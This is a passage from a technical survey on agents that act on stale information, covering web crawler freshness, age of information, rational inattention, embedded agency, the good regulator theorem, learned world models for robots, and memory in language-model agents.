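*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) connects this theorem to the threshold for lost observations. Each step multiplies the squared error by a², and a message of R bits, if it arrives, divides it by about 2^(2R). The resulting change per step, averaged over messages that arrive and messages that don't, has to be a factor of less than 1. For a = 2, messages of 2 bits have to arrive with a probability above 0.8. Messages of unlimited length still need a probability above 0.75, as Sinopoli and colleagues found, so adding detail to each message can make up for very little of what a poor connection loses.

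Practical designs usually need a higher data rate than the theorem's minimum. This is true of the design in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026), which handles disturbances unknown to the designer, and of several earlier designs.

### Sharing looks among many things

A web crawler is a program that revisits web pages to keep a search engine's copies current. It has far more pages than it can visit, and pages usually change without notice. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) define the freshness of a collection as the share of its copies that match their originals at a given moment. They assume that each page changes at random at its own average rate, an assumption that fit well with their observations of 270 websites over more than four months.

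If a page changes r times on average between evenly spaced visits, its average freshness is

(1 − e^(−r)) ÷ r

A crawler that visits a page at regular intervals, once per change on average, keeps its copy fresh 63% of the time. It needs 2.2 visits per change to reach 80%, and nearly ten to reach 95%. Regular spacing helps here too. At one visit per change, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas give 60% if the crawler goes through the pages in a new random order each time, and 50% if it picks each page at random.

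Visiting pages in proportion to how often they change keeps a crawler's copies less fresh on average than visiting every page equally often. Proportional visits give every page the same r and hence the same freshness. Equal visits give slow-changing pages a smaller r and fast-changing pages a larger one, with the same average. Freshness falls steeply as r first increases and then levels off, so the slow pages gain more than the fast pages lose.

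Suppose one page changes once a day and another ten times a day:

| Policy | Average freshness with 1 visit a day in total | With 11 visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to change | 9% | 63% |
| Equal | 24% | 69% |
| Best | 32% | 71% |

With 11 visits a day, the best policy gives about 3.3 to the slow page and 7.7 to the fast one, which is more but not ten times as many. With one visit a day, the slow page gets it and the fast page gets none. An occasional visit to the fast page gives a correct copy for only a tenth of a day on average before the page changes again, so moving even a small share of the slow page's visits to the fast page would lose more correct time than it gained. Here the fast page is like the file whose copy can never yield enough to justify updating it.

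According to lecture slides from Duke University, visiting all pages equally often is always better than visiting them in proportion to how often they change, if changes occur at random in this way. If a page is known to change at 6:00 every morning, a crawler could do better by visiting it at 6:01.

The advice to abandon fast-changing pages also depends on using freshness as the measure, under which a copy that is an hour out of date is as bad as one that is a year out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina's other measure, age, is how long a copy has been out of date. An abandoned copy's age keeps growing, so a crawler that minimises age should visit fast-changing pages more often than slow ones, though less than in proportion to how often they change.

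### Updates that wait in a queue

Sending updates as often as possible can also make an agent's information older. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed this in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012), using a measure called the age of information, which is the time since the sender produced the newest update the receiver has. If a robot took its latest processed picture four seconds ago, its information is four seconds old, whether or not anything has moved since.

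In their model, updates go through a queue and the receiver gets them in order. A robot's camera might send pictures to a vision program that works on one at a time. Let the load ρ be the number of pictures that arrive in the average time it takes to process one. If pictures arrive at random and processing times vary randomly, the average age, in units of the average processing time, is

1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)

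| Load | Average age |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 |
| 25% | 5.1 |
| 53% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 10.2 |
| 99% | 100 |

At a low load, the program waits a long time between pictures, while at a high load it processes more pictures but each one sits in a long queue first, so the robot acts on older ones. The average age is lowest at a load of about 53%, so the vision program should be idle for almost half the time.

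Yates and Kaul, in *Real-Time Status Updating*, extend the analysis to several sources that share a queue. Each source still has a best rate, given the traffic from the others. But much of the problem comes from processing old updates first. If each new picture replaces the one in progress, the formula becomes 1 + 1/ρ, and a faster camera no longer does any harm. This works for pictures of the present scene because the newest one makes the others unnecessary, but it would not work for separate messages that the robot has to read in full.

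### People who choose to be out of date

Economists have used the effort of observation to explain why people respond late to freely available news. *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), by the economist Christopher Sims, sets out a theory in which people can take in only a limited number of bits of mutual information per month or day and choose what to use them on.

In the simplest case, with bell-shaped uncertainty and a loss equal to the squared error, each bit cuts the variance of an estimate to a quarter of what it was. Suppose a shopkeeper has one bit to use, and her uncertainty has a variance of 16 for demand and 1 for a supplier's price. If she uses the bit on demand, the variances add up to 4 + 1 = 5. If she splits it equally, they add up to 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. Two bits would bring the variance of demand down to 1 as well, so she does best to ignore the supplier's price until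 she has more than two.

The shopkeeper attends only to what is more uncertain, whereas a crawler with few visits attends only to what changes less, because their losses differ. The shopkeeper's loss is squared error, so a large error counts for much more than a small one. The crawler's loss depends on freshness, which every outdated page lowers by the same amount.

Sims's limit also leads back to the data-rate theorem. If a quantity is multiplied by a in each period, a disturbance adds variance s, and a person takes in κ bits per period, then the variance after each observation settles at

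s ÷ (2^(2κ) − a²)

This is finite only if κ is greater than log₂ a. For a quantity that only drifts, a is 1 and the threshold is zero, so a person can follow it with any amount of attention above zero, though less attention makes the estimate less accurate.

Ricardo Reis's *Inattentive Consumers* (2006) models a different kind of inattention, in which people pay a fixed cost to find out their situation and make a new plan. They choose when to update and follow the old plan until then. Their information is exact when they get it but grows steadily more out of date, whereas people in Sims's model always have a somewhat imprecise view of the present. Since Reis's consumers update at different times, news spreads slowly through the population and total spending responds gradually. Some consumers find planning too costly and never do it.

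The square-root rule suggests why even a small cost of updating can make people wait a long time, because if the cost falls to a hundredth, the best interval falls only to a tenth. The rule also makes this kind of theory hard to test. Someone who updates every T months is acting optimally if the cost is sT²/2, so almost any delay looks rational for some cost. Evidence that people respond late therefore supports the theory only weakly, unless researchers measure the cost separately or show that people update more often when conditions become less stable.

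### When fresh information is useful

If a robot saw door 7 open 20 minutes ago and nobody has touched it since, the robot's information is old but correct. Ali Maatouk and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, the age of incorrect information, that accounts for this. Its penalty is zero while the receiver's estimate is right. Once the estimate is wrong, the penalty grows with the size of the error and the time since the estimate was last right. Cho and Garcia-Molina's earlier measure of age is similar in that it stays at zero until the original changes.

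A robot can't calculate this penalty for its own record, because it would have to know whether the record is wrong. A sensor on the door could calculate it if it stored its last report, and could then send a message only when the door opened or closed. If the door switches every 30 minutes on average, the sensor sends messages at the same rate, and the robot's record is always correct as long as no message gets lost. If messages can get lost, the robot can't tell whether it has heard nothing because the door hasn't moved or because a report never arrived. The sensor then has to repeat its report now and then even when nothing has changed.

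A wrong estimate may also make no difference to what the agent does. Suppose a robot can take a corridor whose travel time drifts with a variance of 1 per minute, or a lift that always takes 10 minutes. It last checked the corridor four minutes ago and now has to choose. The value of another look depends on how close the two options were:

| Corridor's time at the last look | Value of a look now | When a look that takes 0.1 minutes becomes worthwhile |
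|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.80 minutes | after 4 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 0.17 minutes | after 3 minutes |
| 4 minutes | less than 0.001 minutes | after 15 minutes |

The robot's estimate is equally old and uncertain in all three rows. A fixed interval, including the one from the square-root rule, would be too long for the first case and too short for the last. The square-root rule fits an agent that uses its estimate continuously and loses something with every error, such as a robot following the trolley. An agent that uses its estimate only to choose between options often doesn't need to update it until the choice is close.

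Web crawlers can account for a page's usefulness by how often people request it. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) builds on a standard model in which requests for a page and changes to it both occur at random, each at a given rate. An outdated copy does harm only when somebody requests it. In the example with one visit a day, the page that changes ten times a day should get some visits after all if people request it more than about 2.6 times as often as the slower-changing page.

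To apply such a policy, the crawler needs an estimate of how fast each page changes, and that rate can change too. If the crawler stops visiting a page because it changes too fast, it won't detect a later slowdown. The 2025 algorithm can also use outside signals that a page may have changed, which are sometimes wrong but can reach the crawler without a visit.

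## Agents that are part of the world they model

An agent that decides when to look again relies on a description of how the world behaves, such as how fast a trolley drifts or how often a web page changes. A designer can supply that description for one trolley, but not for the whole world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than it, so it has no room to store a description of everything.

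Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019), using two imaginary characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her thinking is part of what happens in it. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI.

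### Why an agent cannot hold a full model of itself

An exact model of the world would have to include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* that the agent's self-model would then be as large as the whole agent. A memory of N bits can have 2^N different contents, but a self-description of m bits can distinguish only 2^m of them. An exact self-description therefore needs all N bits, which leaves no memory for modeling anything outside the agent.

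This limit applies much less to the agent's program than to the current contents of its memory. A program can contain a complete description of its own source text, by a standard trick called quining. The source text resembles a dynamics model, since it determines how the program will behave but does not specify what is in memory now. A rough self-model is also enough for many purposes. A robot can allow for the 14 minutes it takes to plan without storing a copy of its planner's memory.

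A model inside the world can also change what it describes. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone tries to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the construction crew sees the map and builds the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be right. In a milder case, ten delivery robots in an office building could share a record that shows a corridor as empty. They may all take that corridor, which would make the record false. A consistent mathematical treatment of such cases uses an imaginary device that answers at random whenever a definite answer would contradict itself, but the treatment assumes agents with unlimited computing power.

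### When none of the hypotheses is true

Standard results about learning by Bayes' rule usually assume realizability, which means that the agent initially gives the true world a probability above zero. An agent that cannot store the true world cannot include it among its hypotheses, so it does not meet this assumption.

Suppose a robot checks a door once an hour and considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the door is open at 70% of checks or that it is open at 30%. In fact, each check has a 50% chance of finding it open. Each open door multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each closed door divides them by the same number. After 100 checks, the counts of open and closed typically differ by about eight, so the odds are around (7/3)⁸, or 880 to 1, in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. However long the robot continues, the counts will keep returning to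 equality, so it will repeatedly become almost certain of one hypothesis and then of the other.

Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of averages and hidden quantities. Even without realizability, an agent's total prediction loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, never exceeds a hypothesis's loss by more than log(1/π), where π is the starting probability the agent gave that hypothesis. For the robot with two hypotheses, this limit is one bit over its whole lifetime. The guarantee is useful when one of the hypotheses predicts well, but here the better of the two predicts worse than a coin toss.

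### A model that fits can still be out of date

Memory and time limit a world model in separate ways. The state of 20 doors takes up only 20 bits, but the robot that checks one door a minute has about four wrong entries even at its best moment, and extra memory would not correct them. Extra memory would help the robot record the exact shape of every stone in a castle wall, which may not change for a century but is more than the robot's memory can hold.

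Storing more can even make the second problem worse, because a larger model usually takes longer to think about. Suppose a planner works through every combination of open and closed doors, and needs one second when its model has five doors. Each further door doubles the time. The robot sees all the doors correctly just before it starts planning, and each door switches every 30 minutes on average:

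| Doors in the model | Planning time | Chance that a given entry is still right at the end | Chance that all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 32 seconds | 98% | 84% |
| 15 | 17 minutes | 66% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 9 hours | 50% | about one in a million |

The robot has not moved and its sensors have made no errors, so the whole loss comes from the time it spent planning. A better planner would not try every combination, but any planner that takes time has some lag. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes training agents on a single objective that penalizes them for observing, acting, computing and remembering, though the draft offers hypotheses about such agents and no results.

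### Consequences the agent has not yet worked out

An agent may also have all the information it needs without having worked out what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe but can calculate their consequences only very roughly. This agent has the right world model even though it is smaller than the world. If the laws are deterministic, the present state of door 7 follows from what the agent knows, just as a distant digit of π follows from the definition of π, but the agent still cannot tell whether the door is open.

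Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. No computer can meet that requirement, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. According to Demski and Garrabrant, if an agent simply updated on each fact as it proved it, its beliefs would oscillate wildly, for much the same reason as the robot's beliefs about the door.

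*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a weaker standard that a computer can meet. Each day the program gives every mathematical statement a probability between 0 and 1, which is treated as the price of a share that is worth 1 if the statement is true. The program meets the standard if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

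The price of each statement eventually settles, at 1 if the statement is provable and at 0 if it is refutable. Prices can also approach 1 before proofs are found. Suppose a simple program produces one theorem a day, and the theorems get harder so quickly that nobody could prove each one on the day it appears. If the price of the day's theorem were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 0.1 on each share, with no limit on the total profit. The prices must therefore approach 1 ahead of the proofs. Where the program that sets the prices can find no pattern, as with the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

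All these guarantees concern the long run. They set no useful limit on how wrong the prices may be on a particular day, and the algorithm in the paper is far too slow to use. Delay matters more to a planner than to a mathematician, who can use a theorem whenever it is proved. "Door 7 is open at noon" has a fixed truth value, as a theorem does, but a robot that reaches the door at noon cannot use a probability that becomes accurate at midnight.

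### The good regulator theorem

Given how many ways a world model can fail, a designer might hope to do without one, as Brooks and Agre did. A well-known theorem seems to rule this out. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* *of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system so as to keep some outcome steady. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome Z,

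H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions by a mapping h from states of the system to actions, so that each state leads to one definite action.

For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would make Z less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one action for each state does not change the result and leaves the mapping h.

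The paper's title overstates this result. A table that pairs "cold" with "heat" and "hot" with "cool" is such a mapping, but it cannot predict tomorrow's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the mapping can even be constant. By the theorem's standard, a lamp that is always on in a windowless room would be a model of the weather, because it keeps the room equally bright in all weather. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these unnecessarily complex.

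The entropy measure is also odd, since a heater that keeps a room at exactly 45°C gets a perfect score. The proof also lets the regulator's action depend on the actual state of the system, which is a more important problem for an agent with old information. Conant and Ashby conclude that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the regulator's mapping has to change with them, but they do not explain how the regulator would detect the drift.

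Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that uses a different notion of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with x in that set. Because the pair never leaves the set, this belief stays true as the agent responds to its sensors. The belief may be trivial, however. The lamp's set can include every kind of weather, so the lamp "believes" only that there is some weather. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer who attributes them. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect every successful agent to contain a detailed record.

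### What a general agent has to know

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more of the agent, which must achieve many different goals, some with several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

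From the choices of such an agent, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.37 for goals of depth 5, 0.11 for depth 50 and 0.03 for depth 500.

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7. The observer sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways. If it first turns left, the door must open more than k times in the robot's next ten pushes, and if it first turns right, the door must open at most k times. For k = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 65%, so a capable robot turns left. For k = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so it turns right. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the robot's policy reflects a probability of about 0.7, even if no such number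 appears in its program.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices, so it needs no world model in this sense.

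The observer recovers a dynamics model. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, and distinguish this from work that uses the term for a representation of the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise treats estimating a hidden state with known dynamics separately from learning unknown dynamics. In the theorem, the agent doesn't need a state estimate because it sees the state at every step, and the dynamics model can't go out of date because the probabilities are fixed. The theorem therefore implies that a capable delivery robot must have learned how often doors switch and what pushing them does, but it doesn't establish whether the robot has any idea which doors are open now.

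Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The proof shows that an agent can know the world's transition probabilities without knowing its current state. An optimal agent for the goals in the proof makes an informed first choice and can then move entirely at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same, in which case the agent can never tell where it is or whether it has achieved its goal. It depends on goals that refer to the true states and have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know the transition probabilities.

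These theorems count only partly against Brooks. They imply that an agent with varied, distant goals must learn how the world works, but they don't weaken his advice to find out the world's current state by looking at it.

### Tracking a world that seems to change

Richens and colleagues also infer that an agent in a domain too complicated to model in advance will have to keep learning while it acts. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton start from that situation in *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They hypothesize that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, which can neither perceive the world's full state nor represent the right action for every state. They do not expect faster computers to close the gap, because better sensors deliver more data to process and the world contains other agents whose computers are also getting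 faster.

If the hypothesis is right, an agent should often track, meaning that it keeps adjusting a small model to its present surroundings, whereas a conventional learner converges on the one model that is best on average. Tracking is useful if the world changes, and Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that it can also be better if the world does not. In their simplest experiment, an agent wanders through a world that is black on one side and white on the other, and predicts which colour it will see. It cannot tell where it is and has only one number to adjust. An agent that kept adjusting this number did better than any agent that settled on a fixed value. They found the same advantage on a small Go board, where a player that kept adapting its evaluation to the current position beat one that had settled on a single evaluation.

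A robot that patrols a building can illustrate the effect. It passes ten doors that are always open, then ten that are always closed, and repeats the round. Its only memory is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the next door is open. After each door it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what it saw:

| How the estimate changes | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Converges on the overall average, 0.5 | 0.25 |
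| Moves 10% of the way each time | 0.25 |
| Moves 50% of the way | 0.13 |
| Moves all the way | 0.10 |

No door ever moves, so a robot with room to store all 20 would make no errors. The small robot does best by treating its surroundings as if they changed, provided it adjusts quickly enough. At 10% its estimate adjusts too slowly, and the benefit is lost. A model too small to include the robot's position goes out of date whenever the robot moves. However, the case for tracking is weaker than the table suggests, because a tracker discards what it learned about the first ten doors each time it reaches the others, and a slightly larger memory would help more than faster adjustment. Sutton and colleagues' results come from a toy world and a small board game, so they show that tracking can work better in a fixed world, but not how often it does.

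### Feedback as the basis of agency

A tracking agent relies on a constant supply of corrections. Some people define agents by this feedback, as devices whose behaviour depends on its own consequences and which thereby steer their surroundings towards some target from many different starting points. A car that moves left whenever another car comes too close on the right is an agent by this definition, but a car that follows a fixed list of turns is not. A car that simulates several plans and picks the best is a special case, with a search inside the larger loop between car and road. On this view, beliefs are a by-product of dividing the work into perception and planning. The division is convenient because without it the car would have to store all its sensor data and search through every combination of explanation and plan. Steering does not seem to require an internal search, however, since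 a tree regrows lost limbs and sends its roots towards water without one, as far as anyone knows.

One objection is that the definition is too broad. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom from any starting point, but most people would not call it an agent. Defenders can reply that agency comes in degrees, and a tree copes with many more kinds of disturbance than a ball.

Another objection is that correcting errors works less well than preventing them. In Conant and Ashby's example, one centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate heat, but only after the blood has cooled. In an icy wind, the cow's skin senses the cold and its body starts producing heat before the blood temperature falls. A regulator that waits for errors can never remove them completely. To act before a cause takes effect, an agent needs a dynamics model, meaning some knowledge of what the cause leads to.

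Feedback depends on fresh information as much as planning does. Suppose a robot tries to hold a trolley at a mark, and each minute it pushes the trolley back by the full error it has measured. If the measurement is current, one push is enough. If the measurement is a minute old and the trolley starts one metre off, the error in successive minutes is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, and the trolley swings back and forth forever. If the measurement is two minutes old, the swings grow, with errors of 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4. The robot can still bring the trolley to rest by correcting only a quarter of the measured error each time, but this takes longer, and its designer has to know how old the measurements are to choose the fraction.

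## Learned world models and language-model agents, 2018 to 2026

A designer can measure how a trolley rolls and write down its dynamics, but can't list everything that may happen in a kitchen while a robot cooks there. Since 2018, many researchers have instead trained neural networks to model dynamics from recorded experience. Such a network can learn how often doors close and what happens when a robot pushes one, but it can't learn from old recordings whether door 7 is closed now.

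### What learning adds to a world model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent with three parts. An encoder compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, predicts the next compressed frame. A small controller uses the current compressed frame and that memory to choose an action. The recurrent network's predictions serve as the dynamics model. The compressed frame and the memory together form the state estimate, which changes with every new frame.

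In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the current frame scored 632 on average. When it also received the memory, it averaged 906, just above the 900 points needed to solve the game. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely on predicted frames. At one setting, it survived nearly all of the 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, because the network had almost stopped predicting fireballs. Better training could correct this error in the dynamics model.

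The Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, update their state estimate in two steps. They first predict the next state from the previous state and the last action, then correct the prediction with the new image, the same order as in a POMDP's belief update. When Dreamer trains on imagined experience, it skips the correction. The third version learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

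Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into modules. A perception module estimates the current state, and a world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the results of possible actions. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task, and would therefore determine what information perception extracts from the senses. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to do this.

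In all these designs, new observations keep the state estimate current. In the games, an image arrives automatically at every step, and the game waits while the program computes. Dreamer can learn where to turn its view in Minecraft if doing so brings reward, but it does not have to learn when looking is worth the time.

Perfect learning might let the robot in the building with 20 doors discover for itself how often the doors switch, but its old observations would be no more likely to still be correct.

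Later models learn from much more varied experience. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained a network on descriptions of 180,000 videos totaling more than 800 days. Given a video of a task so far, the network writes a plan in words and describes what each step changes, such as a skillet going from cold to hot. It can also write several plans and use a second network to pick the one that seems to lead closest to the goal. The network predicts every state from the video it has received, so if someone turns off the stove afterwards, the skillet stays hot in all of its predictions.

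A model can also misread the present before it predicts anything. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately, with questions about the current scene and about what would happen next. GPT-4o named an object's colour correctly in 88% to 99% of cases but identified the path of a moving object in only about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The 11 models tested are now well out of date, so these scores don't show how well present systems perform. Testing the abilities separately is still useful, because better prediction cannot make up for misreading the current scene.

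### Robots that act on old images

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. To save time, the model produces commands in chunks. If the robot stops after each chunk to wait for the next, it moves in jerks, and the scene may change during the pause. If it keeps moving while the model computes, the next chunk is based on an image taken before the robot's latest movements.

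*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduces real-time action chunking, which deals with conflicts between successive chunks of commands. If a robot carries out 50 commands a second and the network needs 200 milliseconds to generate a new chunk, the robot will carry out ten commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready. If the old chunk steers left around a cup and the new one steers right, switching could knock the cup over. The method therefore fixes the first ten commands of the new chunk to match those the robot will already have carried out, and generates the rest to continue from them. Black and colleagues report that robots could perform delicate tasks such as lighting a match despite long delays. The motion becomes continuous, but the new commands are still based on an image that is 200 milliseconds old when the robot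 starts to use them.

LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video and commands together, also predicts what the camera will show when the next chunk begins. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), which describes the first version, reports that a simple form of this idea often failed. The model tended to continue its own smooth predicted video and ignore the last real image, so the robot drifted from what was actually happening.

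The second version corrects the prediction every time a real observation arrives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, describe a cycle that works as follows:

1. The robot starts to carry out a chunk of commands. The model holds a stored summary of the real images and completed actions up to that moment.
2. The model makes a temporary copy of the summary and adds the current chunk to it, although the robot has not finished the chunk.
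3. From this copy it predicts, in compressed form, what the camera will show when the chunk ends.
4. It chooses the next chunk to follow from the predicted view, so that the commands are ready when the robot needs them.
5. When the current chunk ends, the model replaces the predicted view in its summary with the real one, and the cycle starts again.

Step 5 prevents errors from building up over many chunks, but it cannot correct the commands the model has just chosen. Suppose a person moves a bowl just after the camera takes an image. The predicted view still has the bowl in its old place, and the robot may reach for it there during the next chunk. The next real image shows the bowl's new position, but it can only affect the chunk after that. If each chunk takes as long to carry out as to compute, the image used to choose a command is between one and two chunks old when the robot carries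 out that command.

Zhang and colleagues made the computation much faster. Each chunk in their speed test contains 32 commands, which gives these ages if the robot moves as fast as the model allows:

| Version | Computing time per chunk | Commands per second | Age of the newest image behind a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 927 ms | 35 | 0.93 to 1.85 seconds |
| With fewer steps to generate each chunk | 466 ms | 69 | 0.47 to 0.93 seconds |
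| With all improvements | 142 ms | 225 | 0.14 to 0.28 seconds |

On a conveyor belt moving 10 centimetres a second, an object travels up to about 19 centimetres in the first case and 3 in the last. A good dynamics model can allow for the belt's steady motion, so the remaining danger comes from changes it cannot predict. The faster computation also helps less if the robot carries out commands slowly. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 32 lasts 0.64 seconds, and the images are again up to 1.3 seconds old unless the designer shortens the chunks or starts each computation later.

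The entire sixfold speedup came from simplifying the network's computation and running it more efficiently. The baseline in the table already computed while the robot moved, so the speedup does not measure the value of correcting predictions with real images. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the second version succeeded 93.6% of the time, against 92.2% for the first. But it also had a new image encoding, a new network and different training, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare the same model with and without step 5. They also show the robot picking objects from a conveyor belt and playing air hockey, but report no success rates for either.

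A third method gives better evidence about what helps. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CauSyncVLA*, update the network's stored view of an old image from the robot's own movements and commands since the camera took it. This is a kind of dead reckoning for images. They measured how far the commands computed from the updated view differed from those the same network would give with a fresh image:

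| What the update uses | Average squared error in the commands |
|---|---|
| The old image, unchanged | 0.104 |
| The age of the image | 0.072 |
| Its age, and the robot's position then and now | 0.046 |
| All movements and commands since the image | 0.010 |

Giving the network only the image's age reduced the error by 30%, and giving it the full record of the robot's movements reduced the error by about 90%. These figures come from recordings in which the robot causes most of what changes. If a person moves the bowl, the record won't include it, and the updated view will be wrong in the same way as the old image. The system's one fixed rule for looking again is to wait for a new image when the record of movements grows too long for the network's input.

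The effect on complete tasks was smaller. In LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, the system succeeded in 469 of 500 runs, compared with 459 for real-time action chunking and 456 for the ordinary version of the same base model, which stops to compute. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the test limited the number of actions, not the time. In a separate timed test, the system succeeded in 91 of 100 runs and the ordinary version in 86. The system also cut the typical delay between an observation and the first action based on it from 177 to 83 milliseconds. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in success.

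### Three kinds of old information in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Its tools return text, and the model chooses the next action from a growing log of earlier actions and results, called its context. Many agents also save notes for later sessions. Old information can therefore enter a decision in three ways:

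| Where it is stored | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | the name of a minister who has since resigned | a search, or new training |
| The context | "four seats left", from a query 20 minutes ago | the same query again |
| Saved memory | a user's address from before a move | an update that replaces the old entry |

Developers usually publish the cutoff date of a model's training data, but the date is only a rough guide to how old the model's knowledge is. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) found that models' knowledge often matched versions of web pages from well before the models' official cutoffs, partly because newer collections of web pages contain many old copies. An agent does better to search for facts that change often than to rely on the cutoff date.

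Text in the context is harder to judge, because it was true when it was written and may be only minutes old. The sentence "four seats left" looks the same in the log however many seats have sold since. The delivery robot could calculate how far to trust its last observation of door 7 because it had a clock and knew how often doors switch. A language model has no clock of its own, so it can do this only if the tool results are timestamped and the context includes the current time. Rereading the log, as in self-correction, can reveal an arithmetic error, but it can't show whether more seats have sold.

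Software outside the model can sometimes check whether an agent's information is up to date. Some coding tools reject an agent's edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. The agent must then reread the file, but it does not need to estimate how likely a change was. This works because the tool can compare the current file with the earlier version using almost no computation. An airline can likewise reject a booking for a seat that is no longer available, but a robot reaching for a bowl has no such system to check whether the bowl has moved.

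Saved memory can also go out of date. If a user mentions an address in Leeds in March and a move to York in June, the store may keep both notes, and a search for the address may return the older one. Wu and colleagues included such changes in *LongMemEval* (2024), a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and found that assistants' accuracy fell by about 30% compared with simpler conditions. In the questions about changes, the history always contains the newer fact, so a program can find the conflict between the two notes, as truth maintenance did, but a move the user never mentions creates no such conflict.

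### Replacing the log with a belief state

A language model that is given a log of observations must work out again at every step what they imply about the present. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose giving this work to a separate program, which keeps a belief state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The language model receives only the current probabilities and a fixed description of the task, not the log, and uses them to choose an action.

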